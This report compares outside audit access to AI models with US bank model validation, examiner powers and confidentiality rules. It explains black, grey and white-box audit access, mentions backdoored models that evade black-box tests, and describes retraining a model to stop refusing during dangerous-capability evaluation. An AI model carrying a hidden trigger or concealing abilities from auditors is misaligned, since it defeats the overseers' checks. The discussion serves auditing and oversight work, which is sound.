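# What independent AI auditors should be able to see and publish about models

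## What there is to see in a model, and who looks

For an auditor's purposes, a model is a procedure that turns input data into an estimate or an answer. Banks use models to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, insurers use them to price hurricane risk, and AI companies sell models that write text and computer code. Most of these models are proprietary, meaning that one company owns them and keeps at least part of their workings private. An independent auditor is a person or body outside the company that examines its models or practices and reaches its own conclusions. Auditors need to know what they may see and what they may tell the public. Finance has had rules on both for decades. By 2025 several leading AI companies were letting outside evaluators test models before release, but usually with limited access and under contracts negotiated case by case.

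### A scorecard and a language model

A loan-default model can be small enough to print on a card. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) presents a five-line model, built from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, that estimates the chance that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Being 52 or over subtracts 2 points. The share of the credit limit in use, rounded to one decimal place and capped at 1.5, is multiplied by 10 and added to the score. Having eight or more open credit lines and loans adds 1 point, having a real-estate loan subtracts 1, and having any past payment 30 days or more late adds 9. A second table converts the total into a probability: 2.8% for 9 points or fewer, 14.0% for 10 to 14, 26.8% for 15 to 17, and so on up to 90.0%.

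A 40-year-old who uses 80% of their credit limit, has ten credit lines and a mortgage, and has always paid on time scores 8 + 1 − 1 = 8, which gives an estimated risk of 2.8%. One late payment in the past would raise the score to 17 and the risk to 26.8%, and a lender with a 10% ceiling would flag the application. Anyone can check this arithmetic by hand. Lenders' own models tend to be larger, but *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that lenders prefer logistic regression, which also adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

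A large language model works on a much larger scale. It splits text into small pieces, computes a probability for each piece that could come next, picks one, and repeats. During training, a program adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicted its training text well, and further training then shaped its replies. This makes it a learned model, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules or equations that a person wrote. Data also set the points on the scorecard, but people chose the form of the sum, and a loan officer can dispute each line of it. As a language model processes an input, it also computes a large number of intermediate values, called activations. Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and this unedited text is called their raw reasoning, or chain of thought.

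Two documents together cover most of what an auditor could ask to see. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, describes the data and paperwork behind a credit scorecard. Its text dates from March 2007. For AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a long list of what auditors could see, from model internals to board minutes.

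| What to see | Bank's loan-default model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A score and a probability for each applicant | Replies, and actions where the model can use tools |
| Code | Data cleaning and the sum itself | Software that runs the model, filters around it, standing instructions to it |
| Weights | Five whole numbers | Billions of numbers |
| Activations | Points earned on each line | Intermediate values for every piece of text |
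| Training data | Records of past borrowers and applicants | Very large collections of text, plus examples of good replies |
| Training records | Choice of sample and variables | Settings, saved earlier versions, computing logs |
| Internal test results | Forecasts against actual defaults | Tests for dangerous abilities, records of staff attacks on the model |
| Incident logs | Overrides, unexpected losses | Misuse, failed safeguards, unintended actions |
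| Decision papers | Reasons for the cut-off score | Release approvals, board minutes, risk reports |
| Staff | Modellers, credit managers | Researchers, security staff, executives |

The scorecard's weights are the whole model, and they explain it, but they leave out much that an auditor would want to know. According to the FDIC manual, a normal development sample has at least 1,000 good accounts and 1,000 bad ones, plus about 750 rejected applicants. The rejected applicants never had a loan, so the modellers must guess how they would have paid, and the finished card doesn't show whether they guessed badly. Chi and Birbil's five lines also don't show that they filled gaps in the borrowers' records with the median value. An auditor can learn these things only from the training records and the people who kept them. Those sources matter even more with a language model, because its weights alone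 are almost unreadable.

### Black, grey and white boxes

Auditors borrow their terms for levels of access from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual definitions. With black-box access, the auditor can give a system inputs and study its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor can also see some internal values, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can see the weights and activations and train the model further.

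Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model could help someone make a dangerous virus. With black-box access, the auditor asks a thousand questions and the model refuses every time. The refusals don't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or would reveal it if the question were phrased differently. Grey-box access might show that the opening words of a real answer had a 0.1% probability each time. The auditor would then know that getting only refusals was partly luck, and that a user who kept asking would eventually see a real answer begin. With white-box access, the auditor can train the model to stop refusing and ask again, or search its activations for signs of the knowledge.

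An auditor can learn a lot about the scorecard with only black-box access. If the auditor submits two invented applicants, aged 51 and 52, who both have fully used credit limits, eight credit lines, no mortgage and no late payments, the estimated risk is 14.0% for the younger and 2.8% for the older. With enough such pairs, an auditor could rebuild the card without seeing it. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs to be rebuilt this way. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are for this reason unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a rare trigger sets off. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives direct evidence about the particular system. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, a question researchers have also studied by experiment.

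Even full white-box access does not cover the lower rows of the table. An auditor cannot tell from the weights who approved a release, and cannot reliably tell whether test questions leaked into the training data. Casper and colleagues call access to documents, data, code and internal findings "outside-the-box" access, and it can be useful on its own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods for checking whether its gpt-oss model could acquire such abilities through hostile retraining. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) reports that METR made recommendations based on documentation, without testing the model itself. METR could judge the methods this way, but it could not repeat the measurements.

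Papers define the levels of access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class raw reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes logs, prompts and records of tool use in grey-box access, but no model internals. Readers of an audit report that mentions "grey-box access" therefore need a list of what the auditor could see. The levels also don't reliably show how useful the access is. A company can lend the auditor a "helpful-only" version of its model, which hasn't had the training that produces refusals. Charnock and colleagues count this as black-box access, yet it could help a lot in answering the virus question. The length of access matters too. Charnock and colleagues note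 that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which was too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### Four kinds of people who look

How much of a model people can see tends to depend on their relationship to the company that developed it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own teams may see everything, while outside researchers often see only outputs.

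A company's own validators check models that they did not build. Banks call this model validation and do it before and during a model's use. Management appoints and pays the validators and receives their findings. They need not be employees, since the FDIC manual allows a consultant or a technically skilled auditor, provided the review is as independent as practicable. Internal audit is a separate office that, according to Gomez and colleagues, reports directly to the board. AI companies have safety teams that test models before release. Brundage and colleagues warn of pressure on those teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

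Government examiners are officials with a legal right to inspect a supervised firm, such as a bank. A public agency appoints and pays them, in some cases with money it charges the banks, and they report to the agency. The bank cannot pick its examiner. "Examiners do not validate models", according to the FDIC manual. The bank's management is responsible for validation, and examiners review parts of that work to check whether it was done properly. AI companies have had little experience of anything similar. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, but Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside access to the leading models still depended on the developer's discretion.

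A company usually chooses and pays its outside auditors, and the contract determines who gets the report: management, the board, or sometimes the public, in a shorter version. Brundage and colleagues see a danger that auditors who compete for a company's business will drift towards findings it likes. Insurers or a fund under a regulator could pay instead, though Brundage and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well such schemes work. In AI, philanthropy already covers part of the cost. Evaluators who take no fee still need the company's goodwill to see its next model. This includes the embedded evaluators who have worked inside AI companies since late 2026, with access close to an employee's.

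Unpaid outside researchers appoint themselves. They may have support from a university or a grant, and they report to their readers. The company has no fee to withhold from them, but it controls the product, and its terms of use may forbid the tests they want to run. Brundage and colleagues report that providers also sometimes swap in a weaker version of a model under heavy load without notice, so an outsider may not know which model produced the results. Outsiders do have one advantage over the better-placed groups, which is that they and ordinary users run into behaviour that controlled tests never bring out.

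### Seeing is one thing, publishing another

An auditor's access to a model can be wide while their freedom to publish what they find is narrow, or the reverse. A bank examiner can read a loan model's code, its validation file and the minutes of the committee that approved it, but the law restricts the examiner from disclosing them. A student who puts 5,000 questions to a public chatbot can't see its internals but can publish every question and answer.

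According to the FDIC manual, vendors of scoring models sometimes refuse to show a bank their formulas or code and instead supply a validation report by an independent party. That party may have seen the formulas, but the bank sees only the report, even though it uses the formulas to make loans. Under the manual, the bank may rely on the report's conclusions only if the report gives enough detail to judge the scope of the work and the vendor's response to the findings. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026 also accepts that a bank may never receive a vendor's code or data.

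Vendors usually justify withholding information by calling it a trade secret, meaning that it has commercial value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The points on a scorecard can qualify, as can a recipe for training a language model. Publication permanently ends the secrecy, but an owner can show the material to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and keep the protection. The objection is therefore much stronger against publication than against access, though it still applies to access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with grey-box access can work out details of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and that evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to the next.

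Other interests belong to people outside the contract. A bank's training data holds its customers' incomes and missed payments, and an AI company's logs hold private conversations, so agreeing to an audit does not by itself entitle the company to show them to an auditor. Security is another concern, because anyone who steals the weights has the model, and a precise description of a filter helps people get round it. Misuse is a separate risk, because some test results are dangerous in themselves, such as a transcript in which a model correctly answers questions about pathogens. These risks vary greatly by type of material. Gomez and colleagues put organisation charts and policies at the low end, written procedures in the middle, interviews and incident records higher, and weights, logs and infrastructure details at the top. An auditor could read much of the material in the lower half of the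 table at modest risk.

Readers who cannot see the evidence behind an audit have to judge the auditor instead. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access and methods the auditor used. The public also has an interest in warnings, because a finding that a product is unsafe does little to help its users if it stays private. Standards develop when people can compare audits, but Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who use different scoring rules and assumptions about threats, and public reports that often omit the details needed for comparison. Publication can also make auditors' work harder, because a company can train its next model on their test questions once they are public.

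Researchers disagree about how much secrecy all this justifies. Charnock and colleagues expect controlled interfaces, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements to contain most of the risk. They add that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of wider access may well outweigh the drawbacks. That inference is weak, because companies had mostly volunteered shallow access by then, which is little evidence that the same holds for access to weights or training data. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, but argue that legitimate reasons fall far short of explaining the gaps in public reporting. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that carry out such assessments, and have as much to gain from wider access as companies have from restricting it.

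## How US banks validate their own models

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The Federal Reserve and the OCC then jointly wrote *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which was the main text for the next decade and a half. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Supervision and Regulation letter that carried it. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

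Both texts are about model risk, the harm that can follow when people make decisions with a faulty model or misuse a sound one. A model built to predict mortgage defaults may be accurate and still mislead a bank that uses it for car loans. The main defence in both is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and knowledgeable people who can find a model's limits and get it changed.

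### A loan model goes through the steps

This example uses an invented bank and figures to show the validation steps in the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which is much more detailed than its successor. Suppose the bank's developers use the records of 10,000 past loans to build a scorecard for personal loans, much like the one in the previous section.

The scorecard first needs an entry in the bank's inventory, a list of every model the bank uses, is developing or has recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs and their sources, the date of its last update, the people who built and validated it, and the dates of past and planned validations. The validator needs to see the whole list because models can use one another's outputs. If the bank's forecast of total loan losses uses the scorecard's estimates, an error in the scorecard will carry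 over into the forecast.

The developers' documentation comes next. It should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, what assumptions the developers made and where it may fail. The agencies noted that developers who know a model well may see little value in documenting it, so banks should give them a reason to do so. In this case the developers recorded that 1,500 of the 10,000 records had no entry for late payments, and that they counted those borrowers as never having paid late.

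The validator now reviews the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense and the evidence supports it. The developers disclosed their shortcut with the blank entries in the documentation, but the validator needs the development data to see whether the shortcut did any harm. In those data, 3% of borrowers with a recorded clean history defaulted, compared with 12% of those with a blank. A blank is therefore a warning sign, and the developers have to change the card. All 10,000 borrowers in the data also applied at a branch, so nobody knows how well the card would work for people who apply online.

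The validator also needs a working copy of the model for part of this review. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input slightly and checking how much the output changes. A large jump can be a sign that the model is unstable. For some borrowers, the figure given by Chi and Birbil's card drops from 14.0% to 2.8% on their 52nd birthday, and a validator following the 2011 guidance would want to know why. The validator should also try extreme values and compare the design with alternatives.

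After the developers correct the scorecard, it sorts applicants into three bands. The estimated chance of default within two years is 2% in band A, 6% in band B and 15% in band C. The bank will lend to bands A and B and turn away most of band C. The validator approves the scorecard for branch customers only. If the faults had been too serious to correct, the bank should have rejected the scorecard.

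### Watching the model in use

Validation continues after launch because customers and markets change. The validator checks that the live system runs the approved code and receives the right data. If the credit bureau started sending "80" instead of "0.8" for the share of credit in use, applicants would appear far over their limits. The validator needs the log of code changes and a sample of live inputs to make these checks.

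Another check is benchmarking, which means comparing a model with an alternative. Suppose the card forecasts that 3.6% of the approved borrowers will default, while a credit bureau's model forecasts 5%. The gap needs investigating, but the bureau's model could be the one that is wrong. The validator also studies overrides, the cases in which staff go against the model. Suppose loan officers approve 300 applicants from band C and only 9 of them default, although the card forecast 45 defaults. Under the 2011 guidance, overrides that consistently improve on a model are often a sign that it needs revision. But the officers may have picked the safest people in the band, so the validator needs to see their reasons as well as the results.

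Two years later, the bank can compare forecasts with outcomes, which is called back-testing. It has to use loans that were not used to build the model, because a model tends to match the loans it was fitted to. For *n* loans that each have a probability *p* of default, the expected number of defaults is *np*. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), and about 95% of results should fall within two standard deviations of the forecast. For band B, that range is 120 defaults, plus or minus about 21.

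| Band | Loans | Forecast defaults | Expected range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 60 | 45 to 75 | 66 |
| B | 2,000 | 120 | 99 to 141 | 170 |

Band B is well outside its range, but the card may still be right. Defaults aren't independent, since a recession pushes many borrowers into default at once, and this makes the true range wider. The validator therefore needs the individual loan records to look for a cause. They show that the lending department had started using the card for applications through a new website without asking for another validation. Of the 500 band-B borrowers who applied there, 80 defaulted, or 16%. Of the 1,500 who applied at a branch, 90 defaulted, which matches the card's 6% forecast. At a loss of $5,000 each, the 50 unexpected defaults cost the bank $250,000.

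The card still ranks people correctly, since band B defaulted more often than band A. A validator who tested only the ranking would have passed it, which is why the 2011 guidance recommends several kinds of test. It also recommends early-warning measures, because full outcomes take two years. A count of missed payments in the first six months, split by branch and website, might have exposed the problem before the bank made most of the loans. Even a full back-test leaves out applicants the bank rejected, so band C has outcomes only for the 300 whom the officers chose to approve.

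### Whether anyone listens

The validator recommends that the bank stop using the card for online applicants. The head of consumer lending, whose bonus depends on loan volume, objects. According to the Federal Reserve's 2011 letter, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and the validator will need all three here.

The right incentives come mainly from independence. Validators should generally not build or use the model, or have a stake in whether it passes. The bank can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews. Developers may do some of the validation if an independent person critically reviews their work and adds further checks. The agencies saw less value in criticism from a model's users, who seldom dispute results that benefit them. The head of lending, for example, would complain sooner about a model that rejects too many applicants than about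 one that approves too many.

Competence means knowing both the statistics and the business. The developer is an important source of information, but the validator can't rely on the developer alone. Influence means that the validator can take disputes to senior managers and that risk-control staff can restrict the model's use. The 2011 guidance suggests that a record of models the bank has changed because of validation is a practical sign of influence. It is better evidence than an organisation chart, though a bank with very good developers might have made few changes.

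Internal auditors check the validators' work. They test whether the model inventory is complete and whether validations happen on time, and anyone who helped validate models should not take part in the overall assessment. A bank can also hire outside validators under a written scope of work, but someone at the bank must be able to understand and judge their results. The validation report states the model's purpose, its main limitations and any corrections it needs. Managers read the report, directors hear about significant model risks, and government examiners can ask for the file. Neither the 2011 guidance nor its replacement provides for publication, so rejected applicants do not see the report.

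### When the seller keeps the code

Banks buy many of their models, and the sellers often treat the code or data as proprietary. The 2011 guidance applied the same principles to these models as to a bank's own. It told banks to obtain test results from the vendor, along with evidence about the model's design and intended use, information about the data used to develop it, and a clear statement of its limitations and assumptions. It also told banks to expect vendors to keep monitoring their models and to share the results with customers.

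If the vendor withheld the code, the bank would rely more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and its own records of outcomes. It also had to document any changes it made to the model to suit its business, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, and have a plan in case the vendor went out of business.

These substitutes can reveal a lot. Suppose the invented bank had bought its scorecard as a sealed program. It could run its past loans through the program and compare the forecasts with what happened. That would expose the problem with blank entries, because the bank has records of such borrowers. It wouldn't show how well the scorecard predicts for online customers, with whom the bank has no history. To foresee that risk, the bank would have to know that the vendor's sample came entirely from branches. A description of the development data can therefore be more useful than the code,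 and the vendor may be more willing to share it.

The method also requires known outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. A bank has records of thousands of loans that borrowers either repaid or did not. An auditor who wants to know whether an AI model would help cause a rare catastrophe has no such records, and so can't use this method to make up for missing access.

Under SR 26-2, a bank should still understand a vendor model's soundness, design, development data and performance, and track its results. But SR 26-2 drops the earlier guidance's list of what a vendor should provide. This slightly weakens a bank's bargaining position, since it could previously point to the list when a vendor refused. In September 2026 the OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) records an extension of the comment period in November.

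### What changed in April 2026

The replacement keeps effective challenge, the inventory and the three main parts of validation, but it is much shorter. The agencies now mostly describe "sound practice" where they had written that banks "should" do something.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
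| Meaning of "model" | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex methods of this kind, without simple arithmetic or purely rule-based software |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Use before validation | Where validation isn't feasible, with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with other controls |
| Independence | Generally no role in building or using the model | Enough to stay objective; rigour matters more than structure |
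| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Departure from the guidance | No statement | No supervisory criticism for this alone |

A bank below the $30 billion line may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC had already told community banks they didn't need to validate models every year, and that examiners wouldn't criticise a bank solely for how often it validated its models if the frequency suited its risks.

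Larger banks, too, can now depart from the guidance without facing criticism for that alone. Under a footnote, the agencies may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. An examiner who finds that the invented bank never back-tested its card would have to show that the omission was unsafe, not just cite the guidance. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a uniform definition of unsafe or unsound practices for their enforcement actions. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prioritize Material Financial Risks* (2026) describes the aim as focusing examiners on material financial risks and compliance with the law. A $250,000 loss at a large bank would probably not be material.

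The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope, so the guidance covers a learned model that flags suspicious card payments but not a language model that drafts a loan officer's recommendation. When a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies accept that a validator may do better to measure which inputs matter or to compare the model with others. Validators can use these methods on many learned models, but would find them harder to apply to a language model with billions of weights.

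The exclusion may have removed less than it appears to, because the 2011 definition covered only methods with quantitative output. A system that wrote memos arguably fell outside it already, though a footnote called for rigorous controls on more qualitative methods. SR 26-2 likewise leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for the tools it doesn't cover.

In the April bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk, and banks' use of AI in particular. They had asked banks about AI once before, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). The new request was still only planned in July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the OCC's list of bulletins up to 2 December does not include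 it.

The OCC published a framework for its own examiners on 4 November 2026. It covers "Super Intelligence", the OCC's new name for AI following an executive order. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to give more weight to the possible consequences of a failure than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. High-consequence uses may call for more independent validation. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt the usual model checks to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. The framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that they need not use it to assess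 themselves.

### The dispute over the lighter approach

Supporters of the change argue that validators have limited time and should spend it on the models that could cause the largest losses, such as a loan scorecard, rather than on yearly reviews of minor models. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, had asked for a risk-based approach that also gives weight to innovation, and wanted agency staff to learn more about AI so that they would drop unfounded worries (CBA, 2025). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026).

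Avoiding models also carries risks. A bank that spends a year on paperwork before adopting a better fraud detector suffers fraud the detector could have caught. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, credits SR 26-2 with recognising this danger, whereas the 2011 text concentrated on the danger of bad models. The piece also defends SR 26-2's exclusion of generative AI, arguing that no fixed framework could keep up with the technology, and reminds banks that their other duties still apply.

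Critics answer that banks now have the least guidance on the models they understand least. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers must settle many questions about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. Pape (2026), *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has attacked a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that they could obstruct the oversight that AI-related risks require, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

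Regulators are still supervising banks' use of AI, however. By June, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have usable tools, though he accepts that the recent guidance stopped short of AI rules.

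The more serious worry is that validators have lost influence inside the bank. Under the 2011 guidance, a validator in a dispute with the head of lending could warn that examiners would expect the model to be fixed. That warning is less persuasive now, unless the fault is serious enough to be unsafe or illegal. The change may matter little at a bank with a strong risk department, but a validator with little standing has lost outside support. SR 26-2 cites supervisory experience and industry feedback for the change, but gives no figures on how many faulty models validation caught under the old guidance or what the checks cost.

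## What bank examiners may see and must keep secret

US bank supervision depends on examiners having near-total access to banks and keeping what they learn secret. Banks never agreed to this arrangement, though commentators often call it a bargain. The access is compulsory, and Congress and the agencies wrote the secrecy rules.

### The power to look

Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners* section (12 U.S.C. 481), the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, sends examiners to every national bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They may examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The same law, as reproduced by the Federal Reserve, extends these powers to affiliates, which are companies under common ownership with the bank. Section 1820 of the U.S. Code gives the FDIC similar powers over the banks it insures. It also requires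 a full on-site examination of most banks every 12 months, and of smaller banks in good condition every 18 months.

An outside evaluator at an AI company can see only what its contract allows, but a bank examiner isn't limited in this way. If the loan records suggest that something went wrong with online applicants, the examiner can ask for the website's code and the lending department's emails, and can ask to speak to the head of lending.

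Under 12 U.S.C. 1867, part of the Bank Service Company Act, regulators may also examine services that another company performs for a bank, such as bookkeeping, as if the bank did the work on its own premises. A vendor that refuses to show its code to a bank may therefore have to show it to an examiner, if the Act covers its service.

Legal advice is harder to share, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider usually loses the attorney-client privilege that normally keeps it out of court. Congress made an exception for bank supervision in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x). If a bank gives an examiner a memo from its lawyers warning that its scorecard may discriminate unlawfully, a rejected applicant who later sues cannot argue that the bank gave up its privilege by sharing the memo. As Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains, this spares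 banks from choosing between informing their regulators and protecting the privilege.

The exception covers what happens after a bank hands over a privileged paper, but not whether the bank must hand it over. *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that the bank may refuse, since the privilege exists so that clients can be frank with their lawyers. An AI company that showed a similar memo to a private evaluator would have no equivalent of section 1828(x), which gives it reasonable grounds to withhold legal papers.

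Banks have recently gained some influence over how examiners get information, though not over what they may see. In 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had broken into its email system. They had access for more than a year and a half, according to Finextra's *Industry associations highlight cybersecurity risks at US regulatory agencies*. The breach exposed confidential information that banks had given the agency. JPMorgan Chase and BNY Mellon reportedly stopped sending it some information electronically, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*.

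The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC responded in July 2026 with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. A bank can now flag material such as network diagrams, succession plans or the detailed results of staged break-ins as highly sensitive. Examiners may then read it at the bank, view it on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted copy. They can still take the full document if they need it for the record and their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours of establishing that a serious leak has probably occurred. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, from the securities-industry trade group SIFMA, adds screen-sharing to the methods. All of these let an examiner read a file without creating a second copy that could be stolen.

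### The rules on secrecy

Most of what passes between a bank and its supervisors is legally called confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve's definition, in 12 CFR part 261, covers non-public information that the Federal Reserve creates or obtains through supervision, investigation or enforcement, and anything derived from that information. The OCC's rules, in 12 CFR part 4, use a broader term, "non-public OCC information", which includes examination reports, letters to the bank and enforcement files.

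The same document can be confidential in one place and not in another. A rule that the OCC proposed in August (OCC, 2026) gives the example of a business plan. The copy on the bank's own computers belongs to the bank, which may show it to anyone, but the copy it gave its examiners is confidential. A validation report that a bank wrote for its own use would be treated the same way, but an examiner's letter criticising that report is confidential wherever it is kept.

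Banks, as well as examiners, must therefore keep this information secret. A bank cannot publish the examiner's letter to contest a rating it thinks is unfair, or advertise an excellent rating. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* section makes it a crime for examiners to disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans. The OCC's current rule also suggests that anyone who discloses the agency's non-public information without permission may face criminal penalties under a law on misuse of government property. The OCC now thinks this warning is legally doubtful and deters banks from lawful disclosures, so it proposes to delete it.

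The August proposal would make other changes, some of them large.

| Who wants the information | Current OCC rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's lawyers and auditors | Allowed where the business needs it | Allowed for US firms with a contract and a confidentiality agreement |
| Other service providers | OCC approval, except for some consultants | Same terms as lawyers and auditors |
| Candidate for a senior executive post | OCC approval | Allowed, one candidate at a time, if the board agrees |
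| Possible merger partner | OCC approval | Allowed during good-faith talks, for up to three partners |
| Member of the public, for records at least 25 years old | OCC may withhold them | OCC releases them on request unless it has good cause not to |

The FDIC proposed in June to relax its own requirement for prior approval to share confidential information, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced a review of what counts as confidential. In *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) complained to an audience of bankers that the present definition can stop banks from warning one another about new kinds of fraud.

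The OCC justifies its proposal partly by the public's need to hold the agency accountable. But most of the new recipients do business with the bank or hope to. A depositor, a journalist or a rejected borrower must wait 25 years for the information, and the OCC points out that most of the people involved will have left by then.

### Examiners who stay

Examiners visit a small bank for a few weeks at a time. The largest banks have resident examiners, who work with a single bank all year, often from desks in its offices. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 from the OCC alone in 2012. Resident examiners receive many of the reports that the bank's managers receive, meet the risk staff regularly, and do detailed reviews of one subject at a time, such as credit-card lending or computer security. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to resident examiners.

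Examiners record a fault as a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank must fix it, and the examiners check the repair before they close the item. They also grade the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). According to Bowman, a bad rating can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and count against it when it applies to expand. An examiner's private findings can therefore cost a bank money even though the public never reads them. A private evaluator who agrees to keep quiet about an AI company has no similar way to put pressure on it.

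Examiners who work beside the same bankers for years may come to see things as the bank does, which economists call regulatory capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to study its failures before the 2008 crisis. He reported in 2009 that its bank supervisors were too deferential to the banks and too reluctant to speak up. Section 1820 addresses a cruder form of the problem by barring senior examiners who have recently supervised a bank from taking a paid job there for a year after they leave the agency, but no such rule can stop examiners from wanting to stay on good terms with the bankers they work beside.

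### What the public finds out

Federal law (12 U.S.C. 1818(u)) requires the agencies to publish their final enforcement orders. A typical one is a consent order, in which a bank agrees to fix specific problems, often without admitting wrongdoing. The draft stays confidential until the OCC and the bank have both signed it. Section 481 also allows the OCC to publish its examination of a national bank, after 90 days' notice, if the bank has not carried out the Comptroller's recommendations to the Comptroller's satisfaction within 120 days.

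The agencies also release totals. In the first half of 2024, two-thirds of the largest US banks had unsatisfactory ratings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Bowman Says Big Banks’ Secret Ratings Will Be Reviewed* (2025). Bowman called this an "odd mismatch", since most of those banks met expectations for capital and liquidity. Outsiders cannot see each bank's rating or the reasons for it, so they cannot tell whether the examiners were too harsh or had noticed something the capital figures didn't reflect.

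The fullest disclosures come after a bank fails. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and on 10 March the state closed the bank.

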